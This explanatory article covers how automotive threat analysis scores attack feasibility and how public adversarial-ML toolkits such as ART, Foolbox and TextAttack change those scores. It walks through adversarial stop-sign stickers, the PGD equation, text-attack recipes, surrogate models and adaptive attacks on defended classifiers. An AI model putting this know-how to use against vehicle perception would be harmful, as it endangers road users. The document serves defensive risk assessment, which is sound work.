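# Public Adversarial Attack Toolkits and the Rating of Attack Feasibility

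## What does an attack feasibility rating measure?

A security analyst has to decide how to rate the feasibility of an attack on a traffic-sign classifier, the machine-learning model that identifies the signs in a car's camera images. Anyone can download the code for the attack.

An attack feasibility rating is a judgement of how easily someone could carry out a particular attack. Car makers rate feasibility as very low, low, medium or high. A common method is to score the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires. The points add up to the *attack potential*, and a higher total means a less feasible attack. Public libraries of attack code, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox, complicate this scoring for machine-learning models because they already include some of the work that the points are meant to count.

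### From feasibility to risk

The analyst uses ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, published in 2021. Its procedure for deciding which threats matter is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes TARA as a series of activities that starts with the things worth protecting and ends with a decision about what to do.

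For the sign classifier, the asset might be the classifier's output, and the property to protect would be its integrity, meaning that the label should match the sign. The damage scenario would be a car driving through a stop sign and hitting someone. The threat scenario would be the cause of that damage, an attacker making the classifier misread the sign. An attack path is a sequence of steps the attacker could take to do this, such as computing a pattern, printing it as a sticker and fixing it to the sign.

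The analyst then rates impact and feasibility separately. Each damage scenario is rated from negligible to severe for its impact on road users in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The analyst rates feasibility for each attack path. Where several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility among them, so a single easy path determines the rating however hard the others are. A downloadable attack can therefore change the rating if it is the easiest path.

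Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, through a matrix or formula that the organisation may choose. The manufacturer then avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) applies the standard's example matrix to a lane-keeping system and gets a risk of 5 for a severe impact at high feasibility and 3 for the same impact at low feasibility. At very low feasibility the value drops to 2, according to Breier and Hou. An analyst who overestimates the effort an attack requires can therefore lower the risk value of a life-threatening scenario from 5 to 3 without changing the estimate of harm.

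An attack feasibility rating measures how easy an attack would be to carry out, not how likely it is to happen. *Risk Assessment Graphs*, a 2023 proposal for drawing risk assessments as attack graphs, avoids the word "probability" for this rating on the grounds that nobody can compute it as a statistical frequency. Even a very easy attack may never happen if nobody wants to carry it out. Motivation has no score of its own among the five factors, and the Common Criteria handbook behind the method, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), cautions that, except at the extremes, it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation.

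### Why safety engineers use it

An attack feasibility rating is meant to estimate how hard an attack would be to carry out. Car makers already had a procedure for harm that arises without an adversary, called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). It comes from functional safety, the discipline of keeping a system from hurting people when it malfunctions. HARA covers a classifier that misreads a stop sign under snow. If the classifier misreads the same sign because of a sticker that someone designed to fool it, the car's behavior and the injuries are the same, but a person can now choose the sign, the day and the pattern. Ordinary driving conditions are little guide to how hard that person would find the attack.

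The two procedures share some parts. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) point out in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the safety impact rating in a TARA has to follow ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes combining HARA and TARA into one workflow for the neural networks that perceive the road in highly automated cars. The two analyses start from the same description of the system, identify hazards and threats side by side, and end in safety goals and security goals that engineers can compare. The paper argues for combining them on the grounds that hazards and threats depend on each other, and that this matters most for components as opaque and failure-prone as neural networks.

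Regulation has the same effect. Breier and Hou note that under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer gets type approval, the official permission a model needs before it goes on sale, only if it has a system for managing cybersecurity and has assessed the risks to the vehicle as a whole. So a safety team that would once have left attackers to others now has to rate the feasibility of their attacks.

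### The five factors

ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the rating method open, but its Annex G gives three examples. One is based only on where the attacker has to be, from across a network to within reach of the hardware. Another uses the exploitability metrics of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scheme for software flaws. The third adds up scores for attack potential. It is the only one with separate scores for the attacker's time, skill and equipment, the factors a public attack library is most likely to change. Its example values are listed below.

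| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), up to 1 week (1), up to 1 month (4), up to 6 months (17), more than 6 months (19) |
| Specialist expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
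| Equipment | standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

A total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The Common Criteria handbook gives the fullest definitions of the levels. *Elapsed time* covers noticing that a weakness may exist, developing a method, and mounting the attack. In the handbook's worked example, a terminal protects each user with a pass number. The shortest permitted numbers leave 5,026 possibilities, and the terminal's lockout rule limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. The attacker gets in after about 42 hours on average, which is worth one point. Nearly all of that time is spent guessing. An attack on a neural network may need little computation but long preparation, and the elapsed time includes both.

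*Specialist expertise* is general knowledge of a type of product and of the ways to attack it. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person is familiar with the security behavior of such a product. An expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when different steps of an attack require expert skill in distinct fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. A team of proficient people is still rated as proficient.

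*Knowledge of the item* concerns the particular target and not the trade in general. Public information is what anybody could find on the internet. Restricted information circulates between companies under non-disclosure agreements. At the confidential level only certain teams inside the developer have it, and at the top level only a few individuals. (The Common Criteria names for the last two are "sensitive" and "critical", with the same points.)

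*Window of opportunity* rates access to the target by how much time and how many specimens the attacker needs. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten specimens, moderate if less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult beyond either limit. This may be the least settled of the five factors. In an industry critique that Breier and Hou summarise, Greiner and colleagues report that analysts understand it in very different ways, and that attack-potential ratings in general are inconsistent and often unrealistic.

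*Equipment* includes both hardware and software. Standard equipment is readily available to the attacker, including simple scripts from the internet. Specialised equipment, such as tools for measuring a chip's power consumption, takes some effort or a moderate purchase to obtain. Bespoke equipment must be made for the job, is very expensive, or is under controlled distribution. "Multiple bespoke" applies when distinct steps of an attack need different kinds of bespoke equipment.

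The factors are interdependent, since better equipment can substitute for skill, and skill for time. The steps between levels are also uneven. The largest is in elapsed time, where going from "up to one month" to "up to six months" adds 13 points. For example, an attack that needs an expert (6) and restricted information (3), with unlimited access and standard equipment, totals 13 points if it takes one month and 26 if it takes two. Its feasibility therefore drops from high to very low. It skips the medium and low ratings because those bands are only six and five points wide.

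Part of that jump arises because the car standard's example simplifies the Common Criteria scale it is based on. The Common Criteria scale has a step for each month, so two months scores 7 points instead of 17, which would put the same attack at 16. The handbook also lets evaluators choose values between the printed ones. Its drafters describe the numbers as "not mathematically proven" and expect people to adjust them to the technology. A rating is therefore best treated as structured expert opinion, and a total within a point or two of a band's edge deserves less trust than its label suggests.

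### One attack, added up

A replay attack makes a short example, with no machine learning in it. The attacker records the messages on a car's internal network that report its position in the lane, and later sends the recording back in place of the live signal. The lane-keeping system steers by stale data. ud din and Ahmed score the attack like this:

- elapsed time, up to a week: 1
- specialist expertise, proficient: 3
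- knowledge of the item, public: 0
- window of opportunity, moderate: 4
- equipment, standard: 0

The total is 8, so the feasibility is high. The car leaves its lane at speed, which they rate as a severe impact, and the risk value is 5. Half the points come from the window of opportunity, which makes sense because the attacker has to reach the network both to record and to transmit. The tools, a laptop and an adapter, add no points. If the attacker needed the manufacturer's confidential design data to interpret the messages, the total would rise by 7 points to 15, in the medium band.

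### Two scales whose labels run in opposite directions

The attack-potential method comes from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of information technology products, and was later adopted for cars. ISO also publishes the framework's methodology as ISO/IEC 18045. In a Common Criteria evaluation, a developer claims that a product resists attackers up to a certain level. Evaluators try to break the product, add up the points for any attack that works, and fail the product if an attacker at or below that level could have carried out the attack.

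For that purpose, it is natural to label the bands by what the attack demands of the attacker. The car standard uses exactly the same point totals for its bands but labels them by how easy the attack is.

| Total points | Attack potential required (Common Criteria) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
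| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | Very low |

A difficult attack that scores 21 points is said to need "high" attack potential in the left-hand vocabulary and to have "low" feasibility in the right-hand one. A reader who sees "high" in a risk assessment therefore has to find out which scale is being used, since the wrong guess reverses the conclusion. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe a further variant from EVITA, an earlier research project on the security of in-vehicle networks. EVITA kept the five bands but numbered them from 5 for basic down to 1 for beyond high, so a high number means an easy attack, as a high feasibility rating does.

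The car standard also merges the two lowest bands. Product evaluators give different labels to an attack that scores 5 points and one that scores 12, but a TARA rates the feasibility of both as high. If a public tool lowered the second attack's score to 5, its rating would not change.

### Attacks on the classifier itself

The stop sign with the sticker on it is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. The attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong output, such as a particular speed limit.

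*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, separates changes to the physical world from changes to the digital image. Attackers have made physical changes with printed images, stickers, projected light and 3D-printed objects. To make digital changes, they alter the pixels in software and then need a way to get the altered image into the car's computer, often by breaking into another component first. The same pattern of pixels can therefore receive very different ratings on the five-factor scale, depending on how it has to reach the model.

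The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows the model's structure and learned parameters, and can calculate which small changes to the input will do the most damage. With *black-box* access, the attacker knows neither and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. *Grey-box* access lies between the two. If the supplier closely guards the sign classifier's parameters, white-box access adds many knowledge points to the rating. But if the supplier built the classifier on a published model, much of what the attacker needs may already be public.

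An attacker without white-box access can also use a *surrogate model*, a model in the attacker's possession that does a similar job. The attacker computes the altered sign with full access to the surrogate's internals. A sign that fools the surrogate sometimes fails to fool the car's own classifier, and the attacker can find out only by trying it there.

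## What do public attack toolkits do, and what do they leave to the attacker?

An attacker who uses a surrogate model still needs a program to compute which pixels of the stop sign to change. Without existing code, the attacker would have to write that program from the equations in a research paper. An *attack toolkit* is a public software library that implements published attacks on machine-learning models behind a common interface, so users can run any of them with nearly the same few lines of code. An attack is *scripted* if anyone can run its crafting step, the computation of the altered input, from public code. The other steps, such as putting a sticker on the sign, may still be entirely manual.

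### Four libraries and their upkeep

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the widest coverage. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. The library covers four kinds of attack: evasion (altering a model's input, as adversarial examples do), poisoning (tampering with its training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (recovering private training data). In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) present the library as a tool for defenders of models, and include attacks because testing a defence requires them. An older count by the Linux Foundation gives 39 attack and 29 defence modules.

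A group at the University of Tübingen built Foolbox to measure how robust models are. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the third version, which the group rewrote from scratch. Some of Foolbox's attacks need the model's internals, and others need only its final decision.

CleverHans is a library meant to provide reference versions of attacks, so that researchers who claim a model is robust all test against the same code. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot used to maintain the library, and a University of Toronto laboratory now does, according to Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* page.

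TextAttack does for language models what the other three toolkits do mainly for image models. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) offered 16 published attacks, as well as tools for expanding training data and training more robust models.

| Library | Main inputs | Models it works with | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | images, tables, audio, video | PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
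| Foolbox | images | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 3.3.4, March 2024 |
| CleverHans | images | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 4.0.0, July 2021 |
| TextAttack | text | any model that takes text and returns suitable output | 0.3.11, August 2026 |

PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are frameworks for building neural networks. The dates come from pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page for ART, Snyk's *cleverhans* page for CleverHans, and PyPI, the index from which people install Python libraries, for the other two.

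The toolkits are maintained unevenly. TextAttack is the only one of the four with a release in 2026, which came more than two years after the previous one, version 0.3.10, already listed on QData's *Releases* page in May 2024. CleverHans had no code changes in the latest year that Ecosyste.ms counted, and its developers test it with PyTorch 1.7 and a 2018 version of Ubuntu. PyPI's *Foolbox* page also lists old test versions, such as PyTorch 1.10.1, although Foolbox's developers expect newer ones to work.

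ART is in better shape but also has gaps. Version 1.20.0 added support for recent YOLO models, which find objects in images and so are relevant to attacks on a car's camera. The same version dropped two older frameworks, along with any attacks that existed only for them, according to NewReleases' copy of the notes to *adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. Anyone who wants a removed attack has to install an older release. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* also describes a security flaw in every version through 1.20.1. One component loads model files in a way that lets a malicious file run code on the user's machine. In July 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) still listed no fixed version.

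This neglect has a limited effect on a feasibility rating. An afternoon spent fixing mismatched software versions adds nothing to the elapsed-time score, because anything up to a day scores 0. The attacks themselves also still work, because their mathematics hasn't changed. An outdated library mainly lacks newer methods. CleverHans 4.0.0, for example, contains no attacks published after July 2021.

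### From an equation to a function call

In the image libraries, a *wrapper* gives the attack code a standard way to use the model, and an *attack object* holds the algorithm and its default settings. The output is a set of altered inputs.

ART's wrapper has a function that returns the model's predictions and, for white-box attacks, functions that return *gradients*. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, each measuring how much the model's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The wrapper also stores the permitted range of pixel values and any simple rescaling the model expects. Nicolae and colleagues list separate wrappers for ten frameworks, plus one that accepts any Python function that returns predictions, which lets a user run black-box attacks.

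*Projected gradient descent* (PGD), a widely used white-box attack, shows how much work this saves. When developers train a network, they adjust its parameters to reduce its error. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to increase the error. It takes many small steps, and after each one it undoes any change that has gone beyond a set limit. One step looks like this:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( x + project( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) − x ) )

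The symbols mean the following:

- x is the original image, xₜ is the altered image after t steps, and xₜ₊₁ is the image after the next step.
- y is the correct label, such as "stop sign".
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
- sign turns each number in the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0 if it is zero), so that strong and weak gradients move a pixel equally far.
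- α is the step size.
- project cuts off the total change to each pixel at a limit ε, in either direction.
- clip keeps every pixel within the valid range, such as 0 for black to 1 for white.

For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 0.50, the limit ε is 0.03 and the step size α is 0.01. If the gradient stays positive, three steps bring the pixel to 0.53. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. The total change is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is hard to see. In a targeted attack, y is the label the attacker wants, and the algorithm subtracts the step instead of adding it.

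PGD is a small extension of an earlier attack, the Basic Iterative Method. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) describes that method without the projection and sets the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, so the total change can never exceed the limit. The projection lets PGD take larger steps and keep searching after some pixels have reached the limit.

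In Foolbox, a user can run all of this in a few lines of code. The example on its PyPI page wraps a PyTorch model, specifies the pixel range, creates a PGD object, and lists eight values of ε to try. It then makes one call with some images and their correct labels. The call returns the altered images and a flag for each one indicating whether the attack succeeded.

The user no longer has to derive the gradient, write the loop, code the projection, choose a step size or even know that the equation exists. They still have to supply a working model, correctly labelled images and a sensible value for ε. The example's list of values goes up to 1.0, at which the attack can turn any black pixel white. The sign could become unrecognisable at that setting, and the flag would still indicate success.

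The defaults also fix settings that affect the result. Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) describe a similar library for PyTorch in *advertorch v0.1* and ask anyone who publishes PGD results to state five settings: the loss function, the limit ε, the number of steps, the step size, and whether the attack starts from a random point. In the Foolbox example, the user chooses only ε.

Some toolkits also offer some help with attacking defended models. A defence may filter the image before it reaches the classifier, using an operation that gives PGD no useful gradient to follow. The advertorch library has a wrapper that keeps the filter but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler function, which takes one line of code in the example Ding and colleagues give. This is a simple case of an *adaptive attack*, an attack redesigned for a particular defence. The user still has to recognise that the filter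 is blocking the gradient and choose a suitable substitute.

### Attacks on text

PGD can make a pixel 0.01 brighter, but nobody can make a word 0.01 different. A text attack has to replace whole words or characters, and a reader may notice any of the replacements. TextAttack therefore builds its attacks from four components, which PyPI's *TextAttack* page describes:

- The *goal function* checks whether the attack has succeeded, for example by producing any wrong label or by changing every word of a translation.
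- The *constraints* define which changes are acceptable, such as replacing a noun only with another noun.
- The *transformation* generates possible changes, such as synonyms, typing errors or invisible characters.
- The *search method* decides which changes to try, and in what order.

A *recipe* is a ready-made combination of the four that reproduces an attack from a published paper. The TextFooler recipe, for example, works roughly as follows against a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The search method ranks the words of a review by how much each one affects the model's prediction, then starts with the most important, perhaps "dreadful". The transformation generates words with similar meanings, and the constraints remove any that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. The search method keeps the replacement that most reduces the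 model's confidence in the correct label, then moves to the next word, until the goal function detects a wrong label or no words are left.

A user can run this with a single command that names the recipe, a model and the number of reviews to attack. If the model comes with the library, TextAttack also finds the matching data. To attack a different model, the user writes a short file that loads it, and can supply their own texts and labels as a list. The PyPI page now lists 21 recipes. Users can also build a new attack on the command line by naming a search method, a transformation and a set of constraints, but they need some idea of what each one does.

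Most of the recipes do not use the target's gradients, which PGD requires. They only need the classifier to accept text and return a score for each label, so the attacker can often do without its parameters. A service that returns only a label is harder to attack this way, because the attacker cannot measure progress until the label changes.

An attacker needs judgement mainly to set the constraints. TextAttack's developers examined two synonym attacks and found that the attacks often changed the meaning of sentences, and that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints until human readers accepted the text, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. They also advise against comparing recipes as supplied, because each paper set its constraints differently and a high success rate may only reflect loose ones. An attacker who only has to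 get a message past an automatic filter may not mind clumsy text, but one who also has to deceive a human reader must adjust the recipe.

### The steps of a complete attack

The table below divides an attack path, from getting hold of a model to seeing the target fail, into steps and shows how far public code covers each one. These ratings are judgements based on what the libraries contain, and a step that public code doesn't cover may still be easy.

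| Step | Status | What the toolkits supply | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the model or a surrogate | partly scripted | trained models; attacks that copy a model through queries | find out what the target is; get its files, a way to query it, or a similar model |
| Match its preprocessing | partly scripted | fields for simple rescaling | find out how the target prepares its input, and reverse this afterwards |
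| Choose the goal and settings | partly scripted | defaults and recipes | decide which error is useful and how visible the change may be |
| Craft the altered input | scripted | the whole algorithm | run it |
| Deliver through a file or interface | unscripted | altered data in memory or a results file | save it in a valid format and get it to the model |
| Deliver through a camera | unscripted | crafting methods that allow for some movement | print it, place it, and cope with distance and light |
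| Confirm the effect | scripted on the attacker's own copy, unscripted on the target | a success flag | observe what the real system does |

The first step is harder for some targets than for others. TextAttack comes with 82 trained models, and Petrov and Hospedales point out that companies have an incentive to adapt well-known public image models for their own services. An attacker who guesses the right model can download it and use it as a good surrogate. Where there is no such model to guess, ART's extraction attacks can help by training a copy on the target's outputs. These attacks require query access to the target, however. Few people outside the supplier can send thousands of images to a car's sign classifier and read its outputs, and no library provides that access.

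Preprocessing is tedious and can take a lot of time. Petrov and Hospedales crafted altered images on each of five standard image classifiers and two combinations of them, then tested the images on the others. All five classifiers were free and well documented, but they belonged to two families that required different preprocessing. One family needed the red and blue channels swapped and a different constant subtracted from each colour, while the other needed pixel values between −1 and 1.

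The attack code did not allow a different valid range for each colour, so the researchers had to enforce the ranges themselves. They ran the attack, reversed the preprocessing, and clipped the pixel values to the normal range of 0 to 255. They then limited the total change and rounded every pixel value to a whole number, because common image formats store only whole numbers. Rounding alone can make the classifier correct again. The researchers also needed an older version of Keras, the framework that supplied the models, because a new version no longer accepted their image size for one model family.

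Petrov and Hospedales used ART as supplied but had to modify Foolbox slightly for their experiment. A layman would have been stuck there, because changing a library means reading and editing its source code. This is only one study from 2019, and the Tübingen group rewrote Foolbox in 2020. The study is therefore better evidence that a toolkit may not suit a particular task than that Foolbox is harder to use than ART today.

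The same two researchers searched for attack settings by hand because each run was too slow for an automatic search. For one of their three attacks, the Carlini and Wagner method, they found that two settings mattered far more than the others: the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and the confidence required in the model's wrong answer. They left several others at their defaults. An attacker who knows which settings matter can avoid many slow runs. Experiments would be needed to show how often the defaults are good enough for an attacker who doesn't.

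Delivery varies more than any other step. For a text classifier behind a web form, the attacker pastes in the altered sentence, and for an image service, the attacker uploads a file. Neither step is scripted, but neither needs any skill. Delivery is harder for the car, because a pattern computed by PGD covers the whole image, including the sky and the road, while the attacker can put a sticker only on the sign. The full pattern can reach the classifier only as a digital change, which usually requires a break-in.

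ART does have methods for crafting attacks better suited to physical conditions. One produces an *adversarial patch*, a pattern confined to a small area that the attacker can print. Another, *Expectation over Transformation*, computes the gradient over many randomly altered versions of the image, so that the result still works when the view changes. ART 1.6.1 added a worked example of images that keep fooling a classifier after rotation, according to release notes reproduced by Safety, a service that scans software packages. The user has to decide which changes to simulate. A real photograph combines several, including distance, glare, motion blur and the colours of a particular printer, and the attacker can find out which ones the simulation missed only by testing a printed sticker with a camera.

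An attacker can easily confirm the effect on their own computer. A success flag from Foolbox means that the wrapped model gave the wrong answer. If that model is a surrogate, the flag is only weak evidence about the target. Petrov and Hospedales studied the case in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target and so cannot improve a failed image. An attacker with an account on a web service can instead submit one image after another until something works. For the traffic sign, each attempt means putting up a sticker and watching what a car does, or buying the same camera unit and testing it on a bench.

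## What do the rating standards say about published tools?

The Common Criteria handbook, the source of the car standard's five factors, covers published attack tools in two places. Its chapter on vulnerability assessment explains how evaluators should search public sources for ways to attack a product, and its Annex B explains how to score the attacks they find. Neither has a rule that lowers an attack's score by a fixed number of points when someone has released code for it, so a toolkit's effect on the score depends on how evaluators apply the general definitions.

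Smartcard evaluators have more specific rules. They score the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, and at some point they stop counting the effort of creating it.

### Public does not mean easy

An evaluator searches sources such as mailing lists, security forums and research papers for known weaknesses because, according to the handbook, public information about attacks can "substantially enhance" what a given attacker can do. The handbook adds that sophisticated attack tools on the internet make attackers more likely to use that information.

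The handbook uses "attack potential" for both an attacker's capability and the effort an attack requires, and an evaluation compares the two. The points measure only the required effort, so a published tool can affect the rating only by lowering the points, although the tool could also be described as raising the attacker's capability.

The same chapter warns evaluators not to assume that a weakness is easy to exploit just because anyone can read about it. Whether information is public and whether using it takes skill are related but separate questions. The equation for PGD is public, for example, but a layman could do little with it.

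A toolkit may also affect which attacks an evaluator considers. The handbook has five levels of vulnerability analysis. At the lowest two, it expects evaluators to know what they could learn from a security mailing list and regular bulletins. It expects knowledge from specific conference proceedings and university theses only at the top three. Researchers often publish attacks on machine-learning models as conference papers, so an evaluator working at a low level could miss them. The same attack is easier to find once it is in a well-known library with a web page and a manual.

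These passages also apply to the ISO edition of the handbook. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) confirms that the two editions have the same content and technical wording.

### Scoring downloaded code

Annex B gives examples of software at three levels of the equipment factor:

| Software | Equipment level | Points |
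|---|---|---|
| Internet downloads and simple attack scripts | standard | 0 |
| More extensive attack scripts or programs that the attacker develops | specialised | 4 |
| Very sophisticated software that someone has to produce specially | bespoke | 7 |

The levels depend mainly on how hard the software is to obtain. ART is a large and sophisticated program, and having to write something like it would add at least 4 points for equipment. But the handbook defines standard equipment as whatever is readily available to the attacker, with no limit on size. Anyone can download ART, so the natural reading is that it counts as standard equipment and adds no points. This is an interpretation, because the handbook doesn't discuss extensive programs that someone else wrote and gave away.

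Free tools can also affect the expertise score. The expertise and equipment factors tend to go together because people with little expertise usually can't make good use of attack equipment. Annex B notes an exception when others have created and freely distributed tools that take little expertise to use effectively. This is the closest the handbook comes to describing an attack toolkit.

The four libraries are freely distributed, but the expertise needed to use them *effectively* depends on the target. The handbook also gives no score for the exception, so an evaluator who applies it has to decide whether an attack that once took an expert (6 points) now takes a proficient person (3) or a layman (0).

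Another rule limits how much a toolkit can lower the expertise score. If different steps of an attack need different levels of expertise, the evaluator normally scores only the highest. Suppose an attacker has to break into the car's computer to alter the digital image, and the break-in takes an expert. The expertise score stays at 6 even if the attacker can compute the altered image with one function call. The toolkit lowers the score only if computing the image was the step that needed the most expertise. Elapsed time, by contrast, covers the whole attack, so weeks saved on any step shorten the total, although the score changes only if the total falls into a lower range.

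### Separate scores for creating and repeating an attack

The handbook assumes that developing an attack produces a script, meaning step-by-step instructions for carrying it out on another copy of the product. It gives the attack a single score for each factor, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effort someone would have to repeat if the script became public.

Smartcard evaluators use different tables, which European certification bodies developed with the industry. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) divides an attack into two phases and scores each factor in both:

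- *Identification* is the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works on the product.
- *Exploitation* is the effort of carrying it out on another copy of the product, using the results of the identification phase.

The guidance assumes that one attacker works out the attack and a different attacker, who has the script, carries it out. Its drafters separated the two stages because people who rely on a security certificate need to know how hard an attack is once someone has published a script online.

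A fault attack on a chip shows the difference. The attacker disturbs the chip, perhaps with a pulse of light, at the exact moment and place that will cause a useful error. The first attacker may have to reverse-engineer part of the chip's hardware or software to find that moment. The script then gives the follower the timing and location, so the follower may only have to measure time. In an extreme case, the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares. The script then contains the key, and exploitation scores no points.

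The drafters call full sharing a worst-case assumption, because a criminal group that has paid to develop an attack may not want to give it to its rivals. A public library has already been shared. But it provides less than the script in the smartcard guidance, which is a complete set of instructions for one product. The first person to use Foolbox against a particular car still has to do identification work, such as matching the preprocessing and placing the sticker.

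The evaluator adds the points from both phases to get the final score, so publishing a script doesn't lower the total by itself. The points for identification still count, even though someone using the script no longer has to do that work.

### When an attack becomes mature

When evaluators invent a new type of attack that also works on other products, the time and expertise spent developing it count towards the identification score only until a date set by the certification body, the organisation that issues the certificates. The Joint Interpretation Library describes an attack past that date as "mature".

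The rule sets no minimum age or level of availability for an attack to count as mature. Certification bodies decide case by case and then agree on a common date. PGD would be easy to judge, but an attack published last month with unpolished code would be harder.

When an attack method is mature, evaluators no longer count points for developing the general method, but they still count points for adapting it to a particular product. In its 2025 edition of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* for the EU certification scheme, the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) specifies that if evaluators have to adapt their own analysis software to the product, they score that work separately in the identification phase.

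The EU edition also forbids counting the same work twice. Evaluators who develop complex software for an attack can score it as bespoke equipment, or they can score the time and expertise it took to write. They must not count it again in the exploitation phase. It would make sense to apply the same rule to neural network attacks. An analyst who gives 7 points for a custom attack program and also counts the month someone spent writing it would be scoring the same work under two factors.

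Hardware for running the code adds little to the rating in this edition. As a guide, equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, and the list of standard tools includes workstations and high-end graphics cards, the processors people usually use to run neural networks.

### The line between expert and proficient

The Common Criteria mostly define expertise by what a person is familiar with. The smartcard guidance adds what the person can do, so it is easier to apply to someone using a toolkit.

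An expert needs deep knowledge of the technology and the ability to implement a newly published attack, typically from a paper or patent, or to devise a new one. Redesigning an established complex attack to suit a particular target or get past its defences also takes an expert.

A proficient person needs only basic knowledge of the technology and can carry out an attack by following procedures that someone else has developed and made available. They may adjust settings, but only where something like a user manual describes the adjustments in detail.

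Skill with tools is also enough to reach either level. A person who can operate off-the-shelf tools with the help of their manuals is proficient, and one who can operate complex equipment that they couldn't learn to use from a manual is an expert.

The guidance was not meant for neural networks, but its definitions can be applied to typical tasks with an attack toolkit. The levels below are judgements and do not come from the guidance.

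| Task | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run PGD from a library with documented settings | proficient | follows an available procedure |
| Write an attack from a new paper that has no code | expert | implements a newly published attack |
| Redesign an attack for a particular defence (an adaptive attack) | expert | adapts a method to countermeasures |
| Make a small change to a library's code | proficient or expert | depends on how far it departs from the available procedure |

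On this reading, a toolkit lowers the expertise required for many attacks from expert to proficient, but not to layman, because a person who can install a library, load a model and follow the manual already fits the definition of proficient.

The guidance allows exceptions in both directions. If a procedure is published and well described but very complex to carry out, evaluators can still rate it as requiring an expert. This exception is meant for hardware manipulation. A focused ion beam station, a machine that can cut and rewire the circuits on a chip, takes an expert to operate even when the attack itself is well established and simple. Conversely, if no procedure is available for the exact attack but one is available for an attack that differs only insignificantly, a proficient person may be enough.

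The exception for complex procedures could apply to physical attacks on a car's camera. If getting a printed sticker to work on the road takes experience that ART's manual doesn't provide, an evaluator could justify the expert level despite the public code. The exception would be hard to justify for an attack on a text classifier behind a web form.

Evaluators also have to rate how hard the whole attack would be for an outsider, even if their laboratory has private procedures that make it routine for its staff. A security team with its own unpublished extensions to ART should therefore rate the attack as if it had only the public version.

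### The rules in numbers

The example below is hypothetical, but its point values for elapsed time and expertise come from the 2020 smartcard guidance. In the left column, an expert spends more than a month creating a new attack. In the right column, certification bodies have judged the attack mature, and a proficient person needs just under a week to adapt it to the product. In both cases, another proficient person can then repeat the attack in less than a day.

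| Phase and factor | New attack | Mature attack |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: elapsed time | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Exploitation: elapsed time | 3 | 3 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 2 | 2 |
| Total for these two factors | 15 | 9 |

The total falls by 6 points, all from identification. The follower's 5 points don't change, because the follower had a script in both cases.

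The EU edition gives values for the remaining factors. Standard equipment adds 1 point in identification and 2 in exploitation, and an attack that needs only public information and fewer than ten samples of the product gets no further points. This brings the totals to 18 and 12. A product counts as resistant to attackers with basic attack potential at 18 points but gets no resistance rating at 12, because the scale starts at 16.

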